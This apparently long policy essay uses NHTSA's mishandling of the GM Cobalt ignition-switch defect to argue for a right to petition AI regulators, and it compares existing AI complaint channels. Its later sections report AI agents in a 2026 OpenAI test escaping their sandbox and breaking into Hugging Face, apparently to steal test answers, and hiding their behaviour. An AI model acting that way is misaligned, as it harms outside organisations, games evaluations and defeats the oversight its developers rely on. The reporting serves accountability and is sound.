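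ODI also did little to check what manufacturers sent it. Its director said the office relied on the "honor system". NHTSA could legally inspect companies' records to see whether their early warning reports were complete, but it had never done so. Some companies wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire". Another manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. Staff had asked about inconsistencies roughly three years before the company admitted the omission in 2014, but ODI took no enforcement action until that admission.

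Even accurate reports could go unread. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format, which ODI's software for sorting field reports could not read. Over the next two years ODI received thirteen reports about Cobalt air bags that may have involved the switch, but staff reviewed only one of them before the recall. Nobody at ODI noticed the problem until afterwards. Comparing the number of files received with the number read each day would have revealed it.

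### The trooper who worked it out

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, came closer to explaining the air bag failures than anyone at NHTSA or GM. In 2006 two teenage girls died in a Cobalt whose air bags had not deployed. Young examined the wreck and found the ignition in the "accessory" position. He searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts that had switched off while being driven. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. In a February 2007 report, he concluded that the key had probably slipped and kept the air bags from deploying.

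GM gave ODI the trooper's report in June 2007. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, two ODI employees reviewed the file and neither recorded the trooper's theory. One of them, an air bag investigator, noticed from the car's crash recorder that the switch had been in "accessory", but concluded that the air bags had failed because of the long delay between the car's first and final impacts.

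The investigator had the right clue but didn't understand it. According to National Law Review, NHTSA's staff had not realised that these air bags had no power when the switch was in "accessory", and many other advanced air bag systems apparently worked differently. NHTSA's own crash investigators had also named the switch as a possible cause in a report they sent to ODI in April 2007, but ODI told the auditors that its staff did not review it.

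### The decision not to investigate

In September 2007 an ODI screener proposed an investigation of air bags in Cobalts and Ions. The proposal cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths, but did not mention the switch. A panel of ODI managers and staff considered it in November and decided against an investigation, but nobody recorded the reasons.

Staff later told the auditors that the panel had thought the air bags failed because drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The air bag investigator had also argued that complaints were no more common than for similar cars. Friedman gave Congress somewhat different reasons, saying there was no clear trend and that the crash investigations were inconclusive. These explanations may all be true, but without a record from 2007 nobody can tell which one the panel based its decision on.

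NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended the meeting, thought this was a case "we want to jump on". ODI asked the screener who had written the proposal to watch for more crashes, but he left the agency in 2008 and nobody took over the task. In 2010 another screener considered reviving the proposal but dropped it after the air bag investigator found that the rate of complaints was falling.

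Complaint rates were a poor guide to the danger. In 2011 ODI compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked fifteenth for consumer complaints, but in manufacturers' reports it ranked fourth for fatal incidents and second for incidents with injuries. People who die in a crash can't file a complaint, and their families may not know that an air bag should have deployed.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out that NHTSA had often acted on less. Of the 39 air bag investigations it had opened since 2000, 26 began with fewer than ten complaints. One began with a single complaint that an air bag had cut someone's ear. This comparison makes the lack of a trend a weak reason to ignore four deaths, though it doesn't prove that every Cobalt complaint was sound.

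### What GM withheld, and what NHTSA admitted

Friedman told Congress that GM had held important information. It knew of a link between the switch and the air bags, had changed the part, and appeared to have discussed with suppliers how the air bag software treated the key's position. At the time, NHTSA was investigating whether GM had broken the law by reporting the defect late.

NHTSA had an interest in blaming GM, and the 2015 audit did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have. But an outsider could not easily have discovered that GM had quietly changed the switch. If NHTSA had known about the redesign in 2007, it would have had good reason to ask what was wrong with the old switch.

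Hidden evidence doesn't excuse NHTSA's failure to investigate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) reports the majority staff's conclusion that NHTSA had "ample information" by 2007 to identify a possible defect. That seems right, because NHTSA did not need proof of a cover-up to open an investigation, and investigating was the best way to find such proof.

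NHTSA largely accepted the criticism in a June 2015 review of its own conduct. It admitted that it had failed to hold GM to account for inadequate information and had "discounted or not fully investigated" other people's theories, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015). The review blamed no individual. Mark Rosekind, who headed the agency by then, said that GM had concealed the problem and that nobody at NHTSA had intentionally hidden it, according to the Associated Press' *Safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015).

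The agency promised to keep records of its panel's decisions and to have crash investigators attend the meetings. It also planned a formal process for contacting lawyers who represent people in relevant lawsuits, according to Aubernon (2015), in *NHTSA Facing The Music Over Role In 2014 GM Ignition Recall Crisis*. This was sensible because lawyers can obtain company documents that drivers would not normally see.

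### Who could have petitioned

Several people knew enough to write a useful petition long before the recalls.

| Who | What they knew | By when | What may have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cobalt owner who sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM | A touch on the key chain stopped the engine, and a dealer's service manager had reproduced it | June 2005 | She had already told both GM and NHTSA |
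| The lawyer for a family bereaved in a July 2005 crash | Experts thought the air bags should have deployed | April 2006 | The lawyer's duty was to the family |
| Keith Young, the trooper | The likely mechanism and five similar complaints | February 2007 | He had finished the crash report he was responsible for |
| NHTSA's crash investigators | The switch was one possible cause | April 2007 | They worked for NHTSA and had reported to ODI |
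| A lawyer and an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt | GM had changed the switch without changing its number | 2013 | They were pursuing a lawsuit |

The last column is guesswork. Some of these people may not have known they could petition. Damavandi and Astvansh suspect that few vehicle owners even know NHTSA exists, and a person who has already complained may reasonably think the agency has been told.

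Mary Ruddy, whose daughter died in a 2005 Cobalt, contacted NHTSA repeatedly and said she got only form letters. Friedman explained that the agency does not necessarily answer complaints, because it uses them to look for problems. Ruddy might not have had enough evidence to get an investigation, but if she had petitioned, NHTSA would have had to give her a decision and publish its reasons for any denial.

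Young's evidence would have made the best early petition. It included a fatal crash, a mechanism, GM's bulletin and other drivers' complaints. If he had turned his report into a petition that reached NHTSA on 1 March 2007, the agency's deadline to answer would have been 29 June, more than four months before the panel met. If NHTSA had taken 339 days, the average in the later audit's first sample, he would have had an answer in February 2008, six years before the recall.

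The main benefit of a petition would have been to make someone at ODI respond to his theory. The panel discussed air bags without discussing the switch. A petition that connected the two would have forced staff to find out whether the air bags had power when the switch was in "accessory". They could have asked GM or the supplier, or tested a parked car. ODI could also have asked GM about every change to the switch, as it later asked Waymo about changes to its software.

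Even a published denial could have helped. If NHTSA had written that the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road, families, lawyers and other police officers could have replied with crashes in which neither was true. ODI already had complaints about Ions whose air bags had failed in collisions on the road in 2004. An air bag engineer might also have noticed that belts and bumpy ground could not explain why the key was in the wrong position.

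Even so, the petition might have failed. The same air bag investigator might have reviewed it. When he examined the crash file that November, he saw the switch's position but chose another explanation. The panel rejected a proposal from ODI's own staff that cited four deaths, so a trooper with one crash and five complaints would have had little reason to expect a better result. NHTSA could also have denied the petition because it had other priorities.

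A petition that dealt only with stalling would have met a different obstacle. GM had given NHTSA a demonstration meant to show that a stall in a moving car was not a safety problem. The Center for Auto Safety says GM came away believing NHTSA would tolerate 20 to 30 stalls per 1,000 vehicles over three years. But Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes notes in which NHTSA told manufacturers that they might still have to recall cars that stalled. The two accounts suggest that GM was more reassured than NHTSA intended.

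GM's answers might also have misled ODI. Even an honest employee searching the company's records might have missed the new switch, because it had the same part number as the old one. If ODI had denied a petition, the denial could have made matters worse for a while. GM could have shown it to juries, and ODI's screeners, one of whom compared resubmitting a rejected proposal to "beating a dead horse", already tended to treat such proposals as closed.

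A petition in 2007 would probably have made an early recall more likely, mainly by making NHTSA's mistake visible. A petition in 2013 from someone who could prove that GM had changed the part would have been much stronger, but it would have come too late for most of the people it might have helped.

A plaintiff's lawyer did eventually ask NHTSA to investigate whether GM had reported the defect on time. *Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"*, a critique of the agency's self-review by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, says the lawyer told NHTSA that GM had covered up the defect for years and had not recalled every affected vehicle. Since he complained that the recalls were incomplete, he must have written after they began. The consultancy complains that NHTSA's review mentioned the trooper but not the lawyer.

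### The information gap in numbers

Manufacturers usually know about more incidents than NHTSA does. In Damavandi and Astvansh's data, NHTSA had received an average of 44 complaints when it opened a case, while the manufacturer had received 222.

| Stage | Average complaints to NHTSA | Average complaints to the manufacturer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, all investigations | 44 | 222 | 5.0 |
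| Opening, preliminary evaluations | 33 | 136 | 4.1 |
| Opening, engineering analyses | 105 | 325 | 3.1 |
| Closing, all investigations | 93 | 253 | 2.7 |

The gap is narrower at closing, perhaps because an investigation's publicity prompts more owners to write to NHTSA. The figures are rough. For preliminary evaluations at opening, the data set gives an average of 93 complaints to NHTSA and the manufacturer together, which is lower than the 136 for the manufacturer alone. That would be impossible if both averages covered the same cases, so some files must lack one of the figures. A few cases with very large numbers of complaints also raise the averages.

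The usual gap would have made a petition about the GM switch harder to write, but it doesn't explain NHTSA's failure. DeGette counted more than 130 warranty claims to GM about keys that turned too easily, about half the number of complaints NHTSA reportedly had about cars turning off. The two counts cover different things, and GM had many other sources, but NHTSA clearly had plenty of reports. It lacked an explanation that connected them, and GM had information that would have helped NHTSA find one.

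The gap between what the company knows and what the regulator knows could be much wider for AI, because parents who don't notice a wrong dose won't complain. If the pharmacy kept records, it could search a million conversations for the error, while the regulator might have only one letter from a worried parent.

### Whether screening has improved

NHTSA accepted all 17 recommendations in the 2015 audit. A companion to its self-review called for 380 more employees and another $90 million, according to Gardner Web's *NHTSA Promises Recall Process Overhaul*. ODI grew and reorganised its teams around manufacturers rather than vehicle systems, which should make it easier to connect a stalling engine with a failed air bag in the same car.

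Its staff also seem to read complaints more carefully. In 2019 ODI judged that about 43% of complaints needed further substantive review, whereas the lone screener at the time of the earlier audit forwarded only about 10%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the large difference suggests a real change.

The next step, setting priorities, still worked badly. In September 2021 ODI was considering 182 possible defects, each of which should have had a priority score. The 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, found that 74 of them, or 41%, had none. Some of the unscored defects involved alleged fires, fuel leaks and child seats coming away from their bases. One division was missing 16% of its scores and another 61%, so the problem was partly one of management.

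A high score didn't guarantee quick action either. The auditors picked the two highest-scoring problems from each of the five divisions. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of the ten. Three of those five were in the red zone of the risk grid, and ODI had not opened an investigation into them. On average, the ten problems had been in the system for 771 days.

ODI also kept poor records. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 relevant investigation files in the 2018 and 2019 sample. ODI let investigators decide whether to record their dealings with manufacturers, and some kept notes by hand or on their own computers, where colleagues couldn't read them. In one case, ODI decided not to investigate because it thought a manufacturer was about to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the discussion.

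This closely resembles what happened in 2007, when NHTSA left a decision unrecorded and the job of watching the Cobalt lapsed after one employee left. NHTSA agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including one to keep the information behind its decisions, so its records may have improved since. It rejected a recommendation for a standard procedure on negotiating with manufacturers but agreed to record the outcomes of those negotiations.

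### What AI petitions need beside them

A regulator that relied only on petitions would have learned nothing about the GM switch. An AI regulator would also need reports from developers, a safe way for employees to report hazards, and staff who look for hazards themselves.

Developers' reports should include the original complaint or conversation as well as a category. Parents who receive an adult dose from the pharmacy's chatbot might report "bad medical advice", "wrong units" or "app not working", and a regulator that saw only those labels could miss that they describe the same problem. Each report should also identify the exact version of the model, because a developer that changes a model without changing its name can cause the same confusion as GM's unchanged part number did.

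The regulator should then check that the reports are complete. It could choose 100 complaints at random from a developer's own records and compare them with the developer's submissions. If the developer had left out 5% of its complaints, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one omitted complaint. The check would take little effort, and expecting it would discourage developers from omitting complaints. It would not reveal complaints that a developer had deleted or never recorded, which is one reason to protect employees who report such gaps.

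Some GM engineers knew that the switch was weak while NHTSA's staff were still puzzling over air bags. Filing a public petition might have ended an engineer's career. An AI regulator could give an employee's confidential report the same deadline as a petition, send the employee its reasons privately, and later publish a version of them that didn't reveal the source. The law should let employees report hazards even if their contracts or legal settlements forbid it.

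Employees won't always know which flaws are dangerous, however. GM's staff seem to have known the switch was weak for years before they understood how it affected the air bags. A developer's engineers might likewise know that an update had made a model worse at converting units without knowing that a pharmacy was using the model to calculate doses. The regulator is well placed to connect these facts because it hears from both the developer and the pharmacy.

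Language models could help by grouping complaints as well as petitions, even when they are badly labelled. This would have suited the GM complaints, because drivers kept mentioning knees and key chains. Officials should still read a random sample of what the software sets aside and test the software on old complaints about known defects, because a program that replaces an overworked screener could otherwise make the same mistake thousands of times.

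The regulator should also treat its own staff's proposals much as it treats petitions. When managers decline a case that an investigator has proposed, they should write down why, name someone to watch for new evidence and set a date to look again. These steps would have taken the panel perhaps an hour in 2007.

Finally, outsiders can write good petitions only if they can find evidence. Young made the connection because the complaints NHTSA received were public and searchable. The reports from manufacturers were much harder to use. After the recalls, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal proposed a law to make those reports searchable so that independent experts could look for defects, according to *In wake of GM recall, Senators introduced legislation to increase transparency*, from Markey's office. An AI regulator could publish both kinds of report from the start, after removing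 personal details and anything dangerous. A pharmacist who saw one wrong dose could then check in a few minutes whether others had seen the same thing.

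## Where an AI hazard can be reported now

A pharmacist who found that others had seen the same wrong dose would still need an authority willing to act. Several public bodies in Europe and the United States already accept reports about AI from outsiders, but none has to give the sender a reasoned decision by a fixed date.

The table compares each channel with the defect petition, shown at the top, on six questions. It leaves out developers' own forms and voluntary systems such as FLARE-AI because nobody who receives those reports has legal power over the developer.

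| Channel | Who may file | Must the body decide? | By when? | Must it publish reasons? | Can it compel information? | Can it order a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition to NHTSA | Anyone | Yes | 120 days | Yes, for a denial | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 complaint | Anyone | No | No limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 complaint | Businesses that build on a model | No | No limit | No | Yes | Yes |
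| EU AI Act, Article 90 alert | An official scientific panel | No | No limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| California incident report (SB 53) | Anyone | No | No limit | No | No, though the attorney general can | No, though the attorney general can seek fines |
| Complaint to the Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | No | No limit | No | Yes | Yes, often through a settlement |
| Complaint to a state attorney general | Anyone | No | No limit | No | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court |
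| FRONTIER Act incident report (proposed) | Anyone | No | No limit | No | Indirectly, from the largest developers | Only if a catastrophe is imminent |

Many of these bodies have substantial powers. Outsiders simply have no way to make an official decide whether to use them.

### Complaints and alerts in the European Union

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale in an EU country. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The Act sets no deadline for this and doesn't require the authority to give reasons if it does nothing.

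The complaint must also allege that someone has broken the Act. If the pharmacy's chatbot operated in France, a parent who got a dangerous dose from it would have to identify a provision that the pharmacy or the developer had broken. Kevin Clouse had the same difficulty with Tesla's door releases, which no safety standard covered.

A different route applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of these models. Under Article 89, "downstream providers", meaning businesses that build AI systems on a model, may complain to the Office about the model's developer. They must describe the facts, name the provisions they think the developer infringed and explain why.

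The pharmacy could use Article 89, but the parent could not. This makes some sense, because the pharmacy has the logs and knows what instructions it gave the chatbot. But the pharmacy also depends on the developer for its product and may share the blame for the wrong doses, so it has good reasons to settle the matter quietly.

Article 90 comes closest to a petition about a hazard. It lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Nobody needs to have been hurt, and the panel doesn't have to show that the developer broke a rule. The Commission can investigate but doesn't have to. A researcher with good evidence would first have to persuade the panel, which doesn't have to respond to outsiders.

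It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert, but the Commission had started requesting information from developers by 9 October 2026. On that day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke to the panel about the first requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Commission's AI Office could only engage with these developers informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

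A complaint about an older model may achieve little before August 2027. Developers whose models were already on the market before August 2025 generally have until then to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The strictest duties also concern large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms could hurt many children without fitting any of these.

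### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system where developers and the public can report "critical safety incidents".

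The law requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. A member of the public who reports a real danger could therefore get no reply and never learn whether anyone had read the report.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The pharmacy's wrong doses would probably not count even if a child died, because nobody had lost control of the model and it had not deceived anyone.

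Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual anonymous summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so official figures on the system's use should start to appear then. If the office leaves most public reports unread, the figures will be a poor measure of how many people tried to use the system.

SB 53 does protect whistleblowers inside the companies, according to the law firm Steptoe. The GM case suggests this may be more useful than any public reporting form. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Its deadlines also apply to the developers, and it gives the public no right to a decision.

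### The Midas Project's allegation

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation was precise and well documented, but nobody had to answer it.

The allegation concerned OpenAI's own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with a "high" cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had put in that category. The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have added the safeguards before releasing it.

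OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, though it also said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but a company that chooses the less demanding interpretation of rules it wrote and finds ambiguous should expect someone else to check. The attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, there appears to be no public decision. The incident reporting system didn't help the Midas Project, because a company can break its framework without causing an incident.

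If the group had been able to file a petition on 10 February, under a deadline like NHTSA's, it would have had an answer by 10 June, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test (described below). The regulator wouldn't have needed to test anything to decide what the framework required. A ruling might not have prevented the breakout, which involved other models that OpenAI was testing internally, but it would have settled what the company had promised to do about models of this kind.

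### Complaints to consumer-protection authorities

The obvious place for an ordinary chatbot user in the United States to complain is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone can report a company on the FTC's website. The agency looks for patterns in the reports and doesn't resolve individual cases, so the reports work much like complaints to NHTSA.

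Organised groups can send longer complaints. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop it from releasing new models. That July the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a lengthy demand for information. The complaint may have prompted the demand, but the FTC didn't have to say whether it had. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Such inquiries can be valuable, but an outsider can't make the FTC start one by a set date or explain why it hasn't.

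State attorneys general have gone further. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT (MLex, 2025). They had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them to review its plan to become a for-profit company. In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was building its own AI expertise while investigating Elon Musk's company xAI (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

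Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the state accused them of concealing serious risks and aggressively marketing ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose office filed the complaint, called it the first such lawsuit by a state. The complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law.

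These laws are most useful when a company has misled people. If the pharmacy had advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of children's doses, an attorney general would have a straightforward argument. Without such a claim, the state would have to argue that the product was unfair, which is harder. Lawsuits also take a long time, and the state has to choose which cases to bring. When it doesn't sue over a parent's complaint, it doesn't publish reasons that the parent could dispute.

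### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal reporting system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of a broader plan. That plan was a 269-page draft from June, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

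The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up a confidential system through which developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. As in California, the Under Secretary "shall review" developers' reports and "may review" everyone else's.

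The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, because losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. But the public could report only incidents. Only large developers could use the separate system for reporting catastrophic risks that had not yet caused an incident. This would poorly serve a researcher who had found a hazard, because the law would invite a report only after the hazard had caused an incident.

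The bill gives the government almost no way to demand documents. It contains no subpoena power, so a regulator that received a worrying report about a small developer could do little more than request them.

There is an indirect route for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside assessor and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, then read the full report and the material behind it. This would be slower than the letter NHTSA sent Waymo, and the assessor rather than the regulator would choose most of the questions. It could still produce real evidence, and a company that obstructed it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

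The threshold for ordering a correction is very high. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would have to publish the final order, so the developer would get reasons, but a member of the public whose report led to no action would not get any.

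Coverage depends mainly on whether the computing power used to train a model reaches a threshold. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the bill was written with the expectation that training will become more efficient. If a dangerous model were trained with computing power below the threshold, nobody would have to report its incidents.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. This would probably override the main parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California could arguably keep its public reporting form, because the form requires nothing of developers. But its officials could no longer compare the public's reports with what developers had told the state.

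LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. They could then change "may review" to a duty to decide, let the public report hazards, and add a power to demand records. The bill also doesn't protect employees who report their own company.

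The same committee has another bill, H.R. 9477, which a single Republican introduced in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, have a more ambitious proposal: a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts.

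Such a board would fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act. But it would investigate serious incidents after they happen, while a petition is most useful before one does. The transportation board also can't order an airline or a manufacturer to change anything, so a similar AI board would need a regulator to act on its findings. The board would work well alongside petitions, because its report on one developer's incident could be strong evidence for a petition about another developer's model.

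### The agents that reached Hugging Face

The best test of these channels is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent, powered by two of its most advanced models, could carry out cyberattacks. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

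Fifteen state attorneys general described these events in a letter to Altman, drawing on press reports (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and told the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and that OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agent was responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had got into three outside organisations during tests.

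Hugging Face, an outsider, therefore knew about the danger before OpenAI did. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's 72 hours to report would not have started while it was unaware of the escape. Hugging Face could have reported immediately, but it might not have known whose agent it was dealing with, and no official would have been required to read the report.

Other routes existed, but none fitted well. Hugging Face reported a crime, but the FBI's job is to investigate crimes, not to decide whether a model is safe. Hugging Face could also have used California's system, but because nobody was injured, the incident would have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The evaluation group METR later found that agents had taken steps to hide their behaviour, which gives some support for that. In the EU, the complaint routes in Articles 85 and 89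 of the AI Act opened on 2 August, after the intrusion. From then on, anyone could have complained to a national authority, and Hugging Face might have qualified to complain as a downstream provider, but either complaint would have had to allege a breach of the Act.

Officials acted anyway, because the story was impossible to miss.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | European Commission | Said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
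| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to preserve records and stop certain tests |
| Early October | California's attorney general | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI |
| By mid-October | EU AI Office | Reportedly sent both companies formal requests for information |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |
| 4 December | European Commission | Reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies |

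The attorneys general asked for much of what an AI regulator would want in the first week. They listed 11 categories of material for OpenAI to keep, including any notes in which agents explained how to escape its controls, and demanded that nobody at the company be punished for whistleblowing. But their letter was a request, though it warned of penalties if the records disappeared and a lawsuit followed.

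California's subpoena was stronger, but apparently not strong enough to get the state the information it wanted. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This is one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have good answers, but about six weeks after announcing the subpoena, the state said it still did not know how many such incidents the company had found. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta blames the intrusion on a lack of safeguards.

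Europe had better powers, but it was doubtful whether it had the right to use them. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported the first talks two days before the AI Office could compel anyone. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In December the Commission would say only that it was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could start that month or in January.

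The AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt that the Act goes that far. One of OpenAI's two models had apparently been released already, which seems to weaken the company's case for the exemption. A law on AI petitions should avoid this dispute by covering models that a developer uses or tests internally.

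If someone had petitioned an American AI regulator on 1 August, and the regulator had NHTSA's deadline, the decision would have been due on 29 November, by which time California had already sued. The main benefit of the petition would have been a technical investigation by a body with the right to see everything, since a petition would hardly have been needed to attract attention. Arnold and Llerena wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

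The pharmacy's chatbot would get none of this attention, so a right to a decision would matter much more there than it would have for Hugging Face.

### Objections to adding a petition right

Officials would probably object first to the workload. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit. By the earlier staffing estimate, fully reviewing 50 petitions a year would take 17.5 staff-years, or more than two-fifths of a unit of 40. Reviewing 500 would take 175 people, more than the whole office employs.

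That is a good argument for grouping petitions and hiring staff before the right takes effect, but a weaker one for having no right at all. The EU already invites complaints from everyone, and someone has to read them. Most of the extra work would come from checking the evidence properly and explaining the decision, which the public currently has no assurance that anyone does. A legislature worried about the workload could start with the most widely used models and extend the right later.

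Another objection is that a petition might add a duplicate investigation. The FBI, 16 states and the European Commission had all taken an interest in the Hugging Face incident by November, and OpenAI could reasonably complain about answering the same questions repeatedly. Part of the duplication exists because no agency has clear responsibility, so each worried state has to start its own inquiry. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving a single agency priority, which would suit petitions too. The regulator could answer a petition by pointing to an investigation already under way, provided it agreed to decide the petition itself if that investigation ended without dealing with the hazard.

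Political influence is harder to keep out. A campaign group might petition against a model because the group disliked the model's answers on abortion or immigration, and a regulator appointed by a sympathetic government might grant the petition. The FRONTIER Act carries this risk because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. The definition of a behavioural defect offers some protection, because a petitioner would have to show an unreasonable risk of harm, not just objectionable answers.

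The present system also leaves room for political bias. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI are all Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so concern about this incident crossed party lines, but nothing required any of them to treat another developer the same way. An official who can ignore a complaint without explanation can favour a company without leaving any record of it. Published decisions would at least let people compare how the regulator treated similar petitions about different developers. For this to work, an AI regulator should have to publish its reasons for grants as well as denials, since a politically motivated regulator is as likely to target a company it dislikes as to protect one it favours.

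Developers might also object that petitions would penalise companies for disclosing incidents. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, and a company that expected every disclosure to bring a dozen petitions might disclose less. This could well happen where disclosure is voluntary. A legal duty to report, with serious penalties, would reduce the temptation to withhold incidents, and the regulator could take prompt disclosure and a good correction into account when deciding how far to investigate. It shouldn't promise immunity, because a developer could then report a dangerous behaviour and leave it uncorrected.

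A final objection is that Congress should give someone the power to investigate before it gives the public a right to demand investigations. California's difficulty in getting answers from OpenAI supports this, but having both matters more than which comes first. NHTSA already had the power to question GM in 2007, when its panel considered four deaths, took no action and did not record why.
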